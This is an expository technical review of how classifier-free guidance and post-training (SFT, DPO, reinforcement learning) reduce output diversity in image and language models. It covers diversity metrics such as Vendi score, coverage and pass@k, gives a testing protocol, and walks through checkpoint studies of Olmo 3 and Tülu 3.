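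Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a similar model exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They found that guided pictures cluster around one prototype, the picture the model would produce from all-zero starting noise. They tested FLUX-Klein-9B on prompts whose pictures split about evenly between two versions at $w=1$, such as a subject facing left or right. Across 512 starting noises, the share of pictures showing the prototype's version grew as guidance rose. Some pictures still showed the other version at high guidance, as their theory predicts.

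When a prompt doesn't specify a direction, there is no obvious reason for the tilted distribution to favor left or right, so this drift probably comes from the sampler. Both directions satisfy the prompt, so the drift is a loss of default diversity. The experiment did not test prompts that ask for the rarer direction.

### What alignment costs

Benchmarks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show that guidance can make a trained model's images more realistic but less varied. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble some generated one. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance raised the precision of the model DiT-XL/2 from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowered its recall from 0.67 to 0.57. The loss of recall varies between models,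 and for MDTv2 it was only from 0.66 to 0.65, while precision rose from 0.72 to 0.79. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall also fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the guidance scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

Metzer and colleagues put the trade into a single framework. Write $T=\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$ for the logarithm of the ratio that guidance favours. For any distribution $q$ of generated pictures, they define

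$$A=\mathbb{E}_q[T]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)}[T],\qquad C=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(x|c)\big)$$

The alignment gain $A$ is how much more characteristic of the prompt guided images are, on average, than images from plain conditional sampling. The perception cost $C$ is how far guidance moves the distribution of images from that of plain conditional sampling. Both are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

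They prove that no distribution achieves a larger gain for the same cost than the tilted one. The tilted distributions therefore form a frontier, and along it

$$\frac{dC}{dA}=s,\qquad \frac{d^2C}{dA^2}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}>0$$

where the variance is taken over the tilted distribution. The frontier is convex, meaning that each extra bit of alignment costs more than the last. In the glass-table example, going from $s=0$ to $s=1$ buys 0.99 nats of alignment for 0.33 nats of cost. Going from $s=1$ to $s=2$ buys only 0.10 for another 0.14.

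A gain in alignment is not the same as a gain in compliance. About half of the second alignment gain comes from replacing images of glass tables in odd settings with images of showroom ones, which are more characteristic of the prompt but don't comply with it any better.

A practical sampler needs more nats than the frontier minimum for the same gain. For the zebra class in DiT-XL/2 at $s=2$, Metzer and colleagues estimate that it uses at least 10.1 nats, where the tilted distribution would have used 3.9. They measured this on partly noisy images because errors in the trained network swamp the estimates at low noise. The size of the gap depends on the noise level, but they found a gap at every level they tried.

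### How much coverage guidance removes

The same framework gives a measure of variety, the coverage index $N(s)=e^{-V(s)}$, where the coverage loss $V(s)$ is the KL divergence from the unprompted distribution $p(x)$ to the tilted one. If a prompt selected some of the model's unprompted pictures and kept their relative frequencies, $N$ would be the share selected.

Coverage in this sense is broader than the range of valid outputs, so a specific prompt has low coverage even when the model draws everything the prompt allows. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $V(0)$ was 4.0 nats for an animal, 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever. The change from $V(0)$ shows what guidance removes.

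That change equals the alignment gain plus the perception cost:

$$V(s)-V(0)=A+C$$

The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of $p_s(x|c)/p(x)$ equals the logarithm of $p_s(x|c)/p(x|c)$ plus $T$. Averaging over the tilted distribution gives $V(s)=C+\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[T]$, and subtracting $V(0)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)}[T]$ leaves $C+A$. In the glass-table example at $s=1$, guidance reduces coverage by $0.99+0.33=1.32$ nats, leaving $e^{-1.32}$, or about 27%, of the coverage the prompt had without guidance.

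A matching identity holds for whole drawing paths, rather than finished pictures, when the sampler adds noise at each step. Let $I_s$ be the squared difference between the network's estimates of the clean picture with and without the prompt, accumulated over the signal-to-noise ratio and averaged over guided runs. Combining the formulas of Metzer and colleagues then gives a path coverage loss of $\tfrac12(w^2I_s-I_0)$. The program already computes both estimates at every step, so a tester can record this number with almost no extra computation. The formula does not apply to deterministic samplers such as DDIM.

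Metzer and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes to compare coverage with the Vendi score, an established measure of how varied a set of pictures is. They calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the classes in the same order.

| What they compared | Rank correlation with the Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Coverage before guidance, real photographs | 0.60 |
| Coverage before guidance, generated pictures | 0.63 |
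| Coverage lost, tilted distribution, $s=0.5$ and $s=1$ | 0.79 and 0.75 |
| Coverage lost, actual sampler, $s=0.5$ and $s=1$ | 0.53 and 0.46 |

The two measures agree only moderately for the actual sampler, which is the case a tester would encounter. They agree much better within a class, and they ranked the guidance scales from $s=0$ to $s=4$ identically in 28 of 30 classes. Coverage loss is therefore more reliable for comparing guidance settings on one prompt than for comparing prompts.

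In samples from the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein model, the pictures for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style at $w=1$. By $w=6.25$, a recommended setting for that model, corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. But pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at $w=13$. In a larger set of twenty prompts, composite scenes, many of them fanciful, generally lost the most coverage, and views of scenery lost the least. Images for an unusual prompt can thus lose variety quickly as guidance increases, even when they show what the user asked for.

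### "A dog in space"

Metzer and colleagues estimated the ideal frontier between perception and alignment for five prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the same loss in perception, alignment improved more for unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" than for plain versions such as "a dog". The researchers suggest that a less familiar scene leaves more room for improvement. This is the opposite of what we would expect if guidance simply drew every picture towards what is common.

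The mathematics supports that explanation. For weak guidance, the gain for a given shift $C$ away from the unguided distribution is about $\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$, so guidance improves the fit to a prompt more when the unguided pictures vary widely in how well they fit it. A model that puts the dog in space only some of the time would produce that variation. But each gain is measured from that prompt's own unguided baseline, so the result does not show that the guided model draws a dog in space as reliably as it draws a dog.

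The pattern did not hold across models. Metzer and colleagues compared three models using six zebra prompts, each adding a detail to the one before. In FLUX.2 Klein 4B, the more detailed prompts were generally easier to strengthen. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompts mostly became harder to strengthen after the one that added goggles. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the longest prompts barely differed. The zebra prompts varied in detail as well as strangeness, so this test does not directly repeat the dog comparison.

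Some of the zebra pictures also failed to follow the prompt. When the prompt described a zebra pulling a wooden sled, FLUX.2 often put the zebra on the sled. Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out several requested details, including a lantern. Even so, alignment gain rose with guidance for all these prompts, so a tester still has to check the pictures for each requested feature.

Turning guidance down can make a model worse at following unusual requests. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) shows pictures of rare concepts at a range of guidance scales. The pictures matched the prompt poorly at $w=1$ or 2 and had visible distortions at 9 or 10. These are examples judged by eye, without a compliance rate, but they suggest that anyone who lowers guidance to restore variety should retest unusual requests at the new setting.

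## Choosing a measure of coverage

To find out whether tuning or guidance has narrowed a model, a tester must first decide what range of outputs the model should cover. A reference set, which is a collection of real examples such as labelled photographs, can define that range. Image researchers often have one, but people who test chatbots rarely do, because nobody has collected all the good answers to a prompt like "Tell me a joke".

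### With a reference set

Measures that use a reference set start by converting each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a network trained to recognise images. Pictures with similar content should have embeddings that are close together. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) draws a ball around each embedding, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one real picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one generated picture. The paper used $k=3$, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures.

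Recall can rise because a model draws badly. A distorted picture usually lies far from its neighbours, so its ball is large and can contain real pictures unlike anything the model draws. When Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added such outliers to sets of generated pictures, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. They proposed putting the balls around the real pictures instead. Nearest-neighbour coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage index for guidance, is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture. The outliers raised it by less than 2%. The matching quality measure, density, counts how many real balls each generated picture falls into, divides by $k$ and averages the result. An outlying real picture with a huge ball therefore adds little to density, though it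 can inflate precision.

Nearest-neighbour coverage is also better at detecting when rare outputs become rarer without vanishing, which is the usual effect of tuning and guidance. Naeem and colleagues made artificial data with ten clusters and gradually shifted the generated data towards one of them. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not fall until that cluster held about 90% of the generated data.

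Neither score has a natural pass mark. Even when the generated and real data came from the same distribution, recall was only 0.67 in one of their tests, and coverage was 0.97. For coverage, the expected score of such a perfect model depends only on $k$, the number of real pictures $N$ and the number of generated ones $M$. For large sets it is approximately

$$1-\left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^k$$

With $k=5$ and equal numbers of real and generated pictures, this gives a perfect model a score of 0.97. With a tenth as many generated pictures as real ones, it would score 0.38. Models can therefore be compared fairly only if each is scored on the same number of generated pictures.

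Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of quality and diversity measures, including these two, on simple artificial data. Every measure failed many of the checks. For example, none of the diversity measures behaved correctly when the real data formed two clusters and the generated data formed one wide cluster spanning both. The paper concludes that such measures can be used, with care, to compare models, but not to judge whether a model is good. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, responded with a measure whose scores are meant to be easy to interpret. Clipped Coverage counts the generated pictures in each real ball, up to a limit of $k$, instead of only checking whether there is at least one. It then rescales the total so that a score of 0.8 matches the coverage of a set with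 80% good samples and 20% useless ones. In a test on small photographs, it was the only coverage measure that fell in proportion to the share of bad samples.

All these scores give little weight to rare kinds of pictures. If 1% of the reference photographs show glass tables, a model that never draws one loses about one percentage point. A tester who cares about glass tables should score them separately or add more photographs of them to the reference set.

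A poor reference set can also entirely hide a model's lack of diversity. If nearly every photograph in the set shows a wooden table, a model that draws only wooden tables will score well. *GRADE* (2024) notes that it is hard to collect reference images that reflect real diversity.

The choice of embedding network can also make coverage look too low. Naeem and colleagues tested generated recordings of spoken digits by treating their spectrograms as images. The recordings included many different digits, but their coverage was only 0.020 with a network trained on photographs, compared with 0.653 with a randomly initialized, untrained network. For ordinary images, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) recommends features from a network called DINOv2. Metrics using the older standard, Inception-V3, ranked diffusion models below generative adversarial networks, although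 people found the diffusion models' images more realistic.

In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that common embedding networks understate the variety even of real photographs. They correct for this by scoring a second set of real photographs in the same way and dividing the model's score by that result. After this correction, no model they tested exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data.

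### Without a reference set

Without a reference set, a tester can still measure how much the outputs differ from one another. The simplest measure is mean pairwise distance. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, embeds all the pictures generated from one prompt and computes the distance between each pair as one minus their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It averages the distances over pairs and then over prompts. Text researchers do the same with sentence embeddings.

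This average becomes less informative as variety grows. In a large sample split evenly between ten unrelated forms, the mean distance is about 0.90, and with twenty forms it is about 0.95. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure that doubles when the number of forms doubles. The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for unrelated ones, and builds a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ outputs. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

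$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues always add up to 1. When the outputs fall into unrelated groups of identical items, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and the score is the effective number of groups. Sixteen outputs split evenly between two unrelated forms have eigenvalues of ½ and ½, which gives a score of exactly 2. With fifteen of one form and one of the other, the shares are 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the score is $e^{0.061+0.173}$, or about 1.26, so a single rare output raises the score only slightly.

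*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an adjustable order $q$, which changes the formula to $(\sum_i\lambda_i^q)^{1/(1-q)}$. The original score corresponds to $q=1$. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they make the score more sensitive to rare items. The calculations below show this benefit and a danger.

| Sixteen outputs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Vendi score, order 0.1 |
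|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Split 15 to 1 | 0.125 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| Split 8 to 8 | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| Near copies (every similarity 0.99) | 0.01 | 1.08 | 10.3 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 | 16 |

At order 0.1, the lone output counts almost as much as half the sample, but near copies with trivial differences also look like ten separate forms. A low order is safest when the similarity function ignores such differences, for instance by comparing only labels such as "wood" or "glass".

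The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs. The text-to-image tests in *Initialization is Half the Battle* used four pictures per prompt, so the average of 1.80 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is out of a maximum of 4 and is not comparable with a score from sixteen pictures. The score also does not measure quality, since sixteen unrelated patches of static would get the maximum. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a quality measure.

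### Measures for text

Distinct-$n$, the text measure that takes the least compute, measures repeated wording. It is the number of different $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of $n$-grams. Long texts reuse common words, so the ratio falls with length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) warns that this lowers the scores of tuned models, which tend to write longer answers.

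Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is meant to correct for length. It divides the number of different $n$-grams, $U$, by the number that would be expected if all $C$ of them were random draws from $V$ equally likely possibilities:

$$\text{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left(1-(1-1/V)^C\right)}$$

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets $V$ to the model's vocabulary size raised to the power $n$, which makes the correction almost disappear. For pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $V$ is ten billion. With 5,000 pairs, the denominator differs from 5,000 by about 0.001, so EAD is practically the same as Distinct-2. A tester who uses this version still needs to compare texts of equal length.

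Outputs can vary in wording while repeating the same ideas. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people could detect variety of content when $n$-gram measures could not. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that some tuned models' outputs converged in meaning even though their wording was at least as varied as the base model's. Distances between sentence embeddings are better suited to measuring variety of ideas, though they depend on which sentences the embedding network places close together.

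Contradiction-based diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) applies such a classifier to pairs of replies in a set and combines its predictions into one score. This suits questions that invite opposing answers. It suits stories less well because two very different stories need not contradict each other, so one version of the score gives neutral pairs the same weight as contradictions. Contradictions can also come from inconsistency rather than a range of views, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which explained one tuned model's contradictory answers on contested topics.

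If the tester can read the model's token probabilities, branching factor is another option. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of next tokens available at each step. For long outputs, *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates it by averaging the negative log-probability per token over 50 samples and taking the exponential. In that paper, tuned models usually had a branching factor between a fifth and a half of the base model's.

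Many outputs are possible even when the branching factor is low. At 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer has the equivalent of 83 million equally likely versions, although most of them may be rewordings of one idea. Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, together holding up to a tenth of the probability, so their figures leave out much of the tail of the distribution.

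### When a program can check the answers

Some tasks have many valid answers that a program can recognise, such as naming a prime number below 1,000. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, wrote 22 tasks of this type and drew 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. They report three figures:

- *Validity* is the share of answers that are correct.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of valid answers.
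- *Yield* is the number of different valid answers.

Yield is the most direct measure of coverage, but a less reliable model can score higher on it. Suppose one model gives 95 valid answers out of 100, 20% of them distinct, and another gives 60, 90% of them distinct. Their yields are 19 and 54. Yield grows with the number of samples, so a fair comparison needs the same number from each model. Sorensen and colleagues removed duplicates by exact matching, which counts "7" and "seven" as two answers. A tester can avoid this by first converting answers to a standard form. For open-ended questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes a related score, "diversity coverage", which measures how well a set of answers covers the valid ones.

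When a problem has only one right answer, yield is of little use and testers rely on pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. When a tester has made $n$ attempts and $c$ were correct, an unbiased estimate for any $k$ up to $n$ is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

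With a large $k$, pass@k measures coverage because it includes problems that the model solves only occasionally. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and the tuned Think model in 93%. But every model they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Tuning had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

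Pass@k is misleading when answers are easy to guess. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Pass@k also doesn't measure variety of method, since a model that solves a problem one way scores the same as a model that solves it five ways.

### How many samples a rare output needs

An output with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This puts a limit on what small samples can show:

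| Probability of the output | Chance of seeing it in 16 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by an output's probability gives roughly the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same reasoning limits how likely an unseen output can be. If an output never appears in 16 samples, its probability could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 samples without it, the limit falls to about 1%.

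Comparing two models takes even more samples. Suppose a base model produces a glass table in 3 of 300 pictures and the tuned model produces none in another 300. If both models had the same underlying rate, all three tables would come from the same model about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that tuning removed anything.

Dombrowski and colleagues try to estimate from a small sample how many forms a model could eventually produce. They find the closest real photograph to each generated picture and count how many different photographs come up. Early repeats suggest a small range, just as getting only ten different results in 1,000 rolls would suggest that a die has fewer than 1,000 sides. But their formula assumes that all the forms a model can produce are equally likely. A model with a few common forms and many rare ones also produces early repeats, so the estimate would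 leave out some of the rare forms, which is a serious drawback for testing tuned models.

### Mistakes, settings and conflicting scores

Mistakes can raise a model's score on many measures of variety. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem differ from one another more than right ones do, so a model can score lower on variety by making fewer errors. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) makes the similar point that shuffling the words in sentences or adding nonsense does not make the sentences more diverse in any useful sense.

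The remedy is to measure variety again among only the acceptable outputs. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following format instructions, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. Most of the apparent loss on the programming problems therefore came from removing errors.

A quality score cannot be used to measure variety either. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that judges who see one output at a time cannot detect mode collapse, because each copy of a good answer looks good. People who see the whole set can judge variety, but they often confuse it with quality. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that judging variety becomes difficult with more than ten sentences.

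Sampling settings can create or hide a difference between models. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Using the same settings for every model made the comparison fair, but these settings suppress rare outputs. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the rarer token to about 0.05%, and the 95% cut-off then removes it. A test at these settings can show what users will see at the same settings, but not whether the model could still produce the rare token at others.

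Even when measurements are careful, the conclusion can depend on which measure is reported. *Initialization is Half the Battle* tested a new way of choosing the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated each measurement with five sets of random seeds. Recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569 and the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69, both by far more than the variation between runs. Nearest-neighbour coverage barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.597. Density fell from 0.706 to 0.670, so some of the gain in recall may have come from stray generated pictures, which count as covering a wide area because their nearest neighbours are far away.

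### Variety does not show obedience

None of these measures of variety shows whether a model followed a request. If the prompt asks for a glass table, sixteen very different wooden tables get a high Vendi score, while sixteen nearly identical glass tables get a low one. Recall against photographs of glass tables would be low for both sets. Validity can detect the failure to follow the request only if the program checks for the requested feature, and validity is then the same as request compliance.

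### A minimum protocol

The following steps are enough for a basic comparison of default diversity between two models, or between two settings of one model.

1. Write about 100 prompts that leave some feature open, and give the same prompts to both models. If the difference between the models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, 100 prompts will locate the average difference to within about 0.02.
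2. Draw the same number of outputs from each model. Sixteen per prompt is enough to compare typical variety. To look for outputs with a probability of 1%, choose a few prompts and draw at least 300 outputs for each.
3. Run language models at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, then again at the settings that users will have. Compare texts of similar length. For image models, keep the sampler and number of steps the same, and record the guidance scale and its convention.
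4. Decide what counts as an acceptable output before looking at the results. Report the share that passes, count refusals separately, and measure variety on equal numbers of passing outputs.
5. Use two measures that can fail in different ways, such as the Vendi score on embeddings and a count of the different kinds of output. Read some of the outputs as well, because a single score hides what form the repetition takes, as *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes.
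6. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models by resampling the prompts. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average difference. Do this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Do not resample the outputs within a prompt, because the repeats would make the model look less varied than it is.

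## Finding the training stage at which a language model loses variety

To find the stage at which a language model loses variety, a tester needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage. The tester gives every checkpoint the same prompts, draws the same number of outputs at the same sampling settings, and scores their variety with the same measure. The change in score from one checkpoint to the next is the effect of the stage between them. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from two open model families, Olmo and Tülu.

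A small loss of variety late in training doesn't show that the late stage is harmless, because earlier stages may have already removed the variety it would have removed. The base model's starting score is also uncertain, because small changes to the prompt can make its continuations much more or less varied.

### Early evidence

In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety in summarisation, both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that RLHF made no meaningful difference in that study's instruction-following results. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a typical pipeline in a controlled setup. Supervised fine-tuning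 and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs, so which stage appears to reduce variety can depend on how variety is measured.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found very similar outputs across many families and sizes of tuned model. Its Infinity-Chat collection includes a set of 100 open-ended questions, one of which asks for a metaphor involving time. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) prints one answer to that question from each of twelve checkpoints of Olmo and Tülu models, and all twelve compare time to a river. The 100 questions are useful for tracking sameness from one training stage to the next, but they would overstate how common it is in ordinary use because they are already known to produce similar answers.

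### Three routes through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested questions. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and used 500 prompts for most tasks. One version is the base model, and the other 12 were trained from it by three routes: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think and Instruct each have checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

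The main measure was the mean distance between sentence embeddings, which tracks variety in meaning. The table gives the share of the base model's score that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost none afterwards. Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. Think's loss at DPO was smaller partly because it had less variety left by then. As a share of the variety remaining before DPO, Instruct lost 37% and Think lost about 11%.

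Instruct's loss at SFT is misleading because its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. Variety fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, and then fell to 39% and 34% in the later stages. The second round of SFT restored some variety, so SFT doesn't always narrow a model.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including three GPT models, with the reasoning removed. The explanation is plausible because two teachers with similar habits give the student a narrow range of outputs to imitate. But the datasets also teach different things and were applied to different checkpoints, and the researchers did not vary the number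 of teachers while holding the rest fixed. Their results show that the losses vary with the data, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the data determine them.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on variety in any of the three routes. Think gained 4 points of variety and Instruct lost 5, although both used the same method. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though they were trained without a KL penalty. In theory, maximising reward without a penalty eventually leaves a model with a single answer, so training evidently stopped long before that point. The type of reward also mattered. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

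The RL-Zero models were the most varied tuned models in this family, but they were less reliable than Think at doing what the prompt asked. They answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K maths problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. On IFEval, a test of following explicit format instructions, they scored 49%, compared with 79% for Think.

### New words for the same story

On WritingPrompts, which asks for short stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 different ones, and sixteen from Think were equivalent to 2.6. Instruct ended at almost the same level as Think.

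A tester who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more diverse. Part of the increase in the wording score may come from less repetition within each story rather than more variety between stories. The measure treats a phrase repeated within one story the same as a phrase repeated across stories, and base models tend to repeat themselves, which would lower their score.

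The stories also improved, at least as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, which chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the base model's variety could therefore have come from poor stories. Karouzos and colleagues could not separate good variety from bad here, because no program can check whether a story is good.

### Turning the reasoning off

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct doesn't, so the reasoning itself could have made Think's answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply. They scored only the final answers, both with and without reasoning.

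On most tasks, suppressing the model's reasoning left its answers just as similar and made them less accurate. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the reasoning recovers no variety on any task, and that the loss of variety is in the model's weights.

Their own scores for summaries contradict the first part of that conclusion. Without reasoning, the variety of Think's summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For one set of news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. Much of this increase could be due to lower quality, since the judge preferred those news summaries to the reference summary 48 percentage points less often. Outside summarisation, the evidence supports their view. Variety in stories rose by only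 0.046, a small part of the gap to the base model, and variety in HumanEval programs fell.

### Removing errors or narrowing correct answers

On tasks that a program can check, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the loss on IFEval remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks and less than 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all the measured loss came from writing fewer broken programs.

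These percentages are less exact than they look. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two of them, and the base model produced none in 16 attempts on about half of the geometry problems. Its variety score for correct geometry answers therefore comes mainly from the easier problems.

The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample repeatedly and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

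A model whose answers become less varied can also settle on a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the majority answer across repeated attempts was less accurate than a single answer for every model tested. The share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think.

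It is less clear whether SFT usually removes correct but rare solutions. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that during SFT on reasoning tasks, pass@1 improves but pass@k falls rapidly, and that reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k. In algebra, however, Olmo 3's pass@16 rose from 75.6% for the base model to 78.8% after Think's SFT and 83.2% after Instruct's. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal the loss, or the new SFT data may have taught the model more than it removed.

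### Does SFT create the sameness or reveal it?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness begins in pretraining, and that SFT only reveals and amplifies it. They started by sampling 50 answers to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. They report similarity, and subtracting it from 1 gives the mean distance between answers:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Share of remaining distance removed by DPO |
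|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 13% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 32% |

Answers were already similar after SFT, and the questions with the most uniform answers then mostly remained the most uniform after later stages. Fortier and colleagues call the effect of these later stages modest. That fits Olmo 3, but in Tülu 3, DPO removed about a third of the remaining variety. The comparison also omits the base models, so we can't tell from it how much variety SFT removed.

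For the 7B Instruct model, Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed 37% of the remaining variety, compared with 15% in the table. The difference is mostly due to their choice of tasks. DPO removed 66% of the remaining variety in one set of news summaries but only 18% in stories.

#### The metaphor experiments

To find out what SFT can change, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the thing the topic is compared to. None of the thirty used the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors for each test topic. Some vehicles were still clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, a topic's most common vehicle appeared in 39% of its metaphors.

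Next they added a single example for each topic. When that example used the favourite vehicle, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle's share reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried food metaphors that the model had not produced before, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. The model learned none of these, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt.

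A single copy of the sandwich metaphor did not teach the model to compare time to a sandwich, but five to seven copies did, even though seven copies were less than 1% of the training set. The paper's summary that SFT can amplify convergence "but not introduce it" is therefore too broad.

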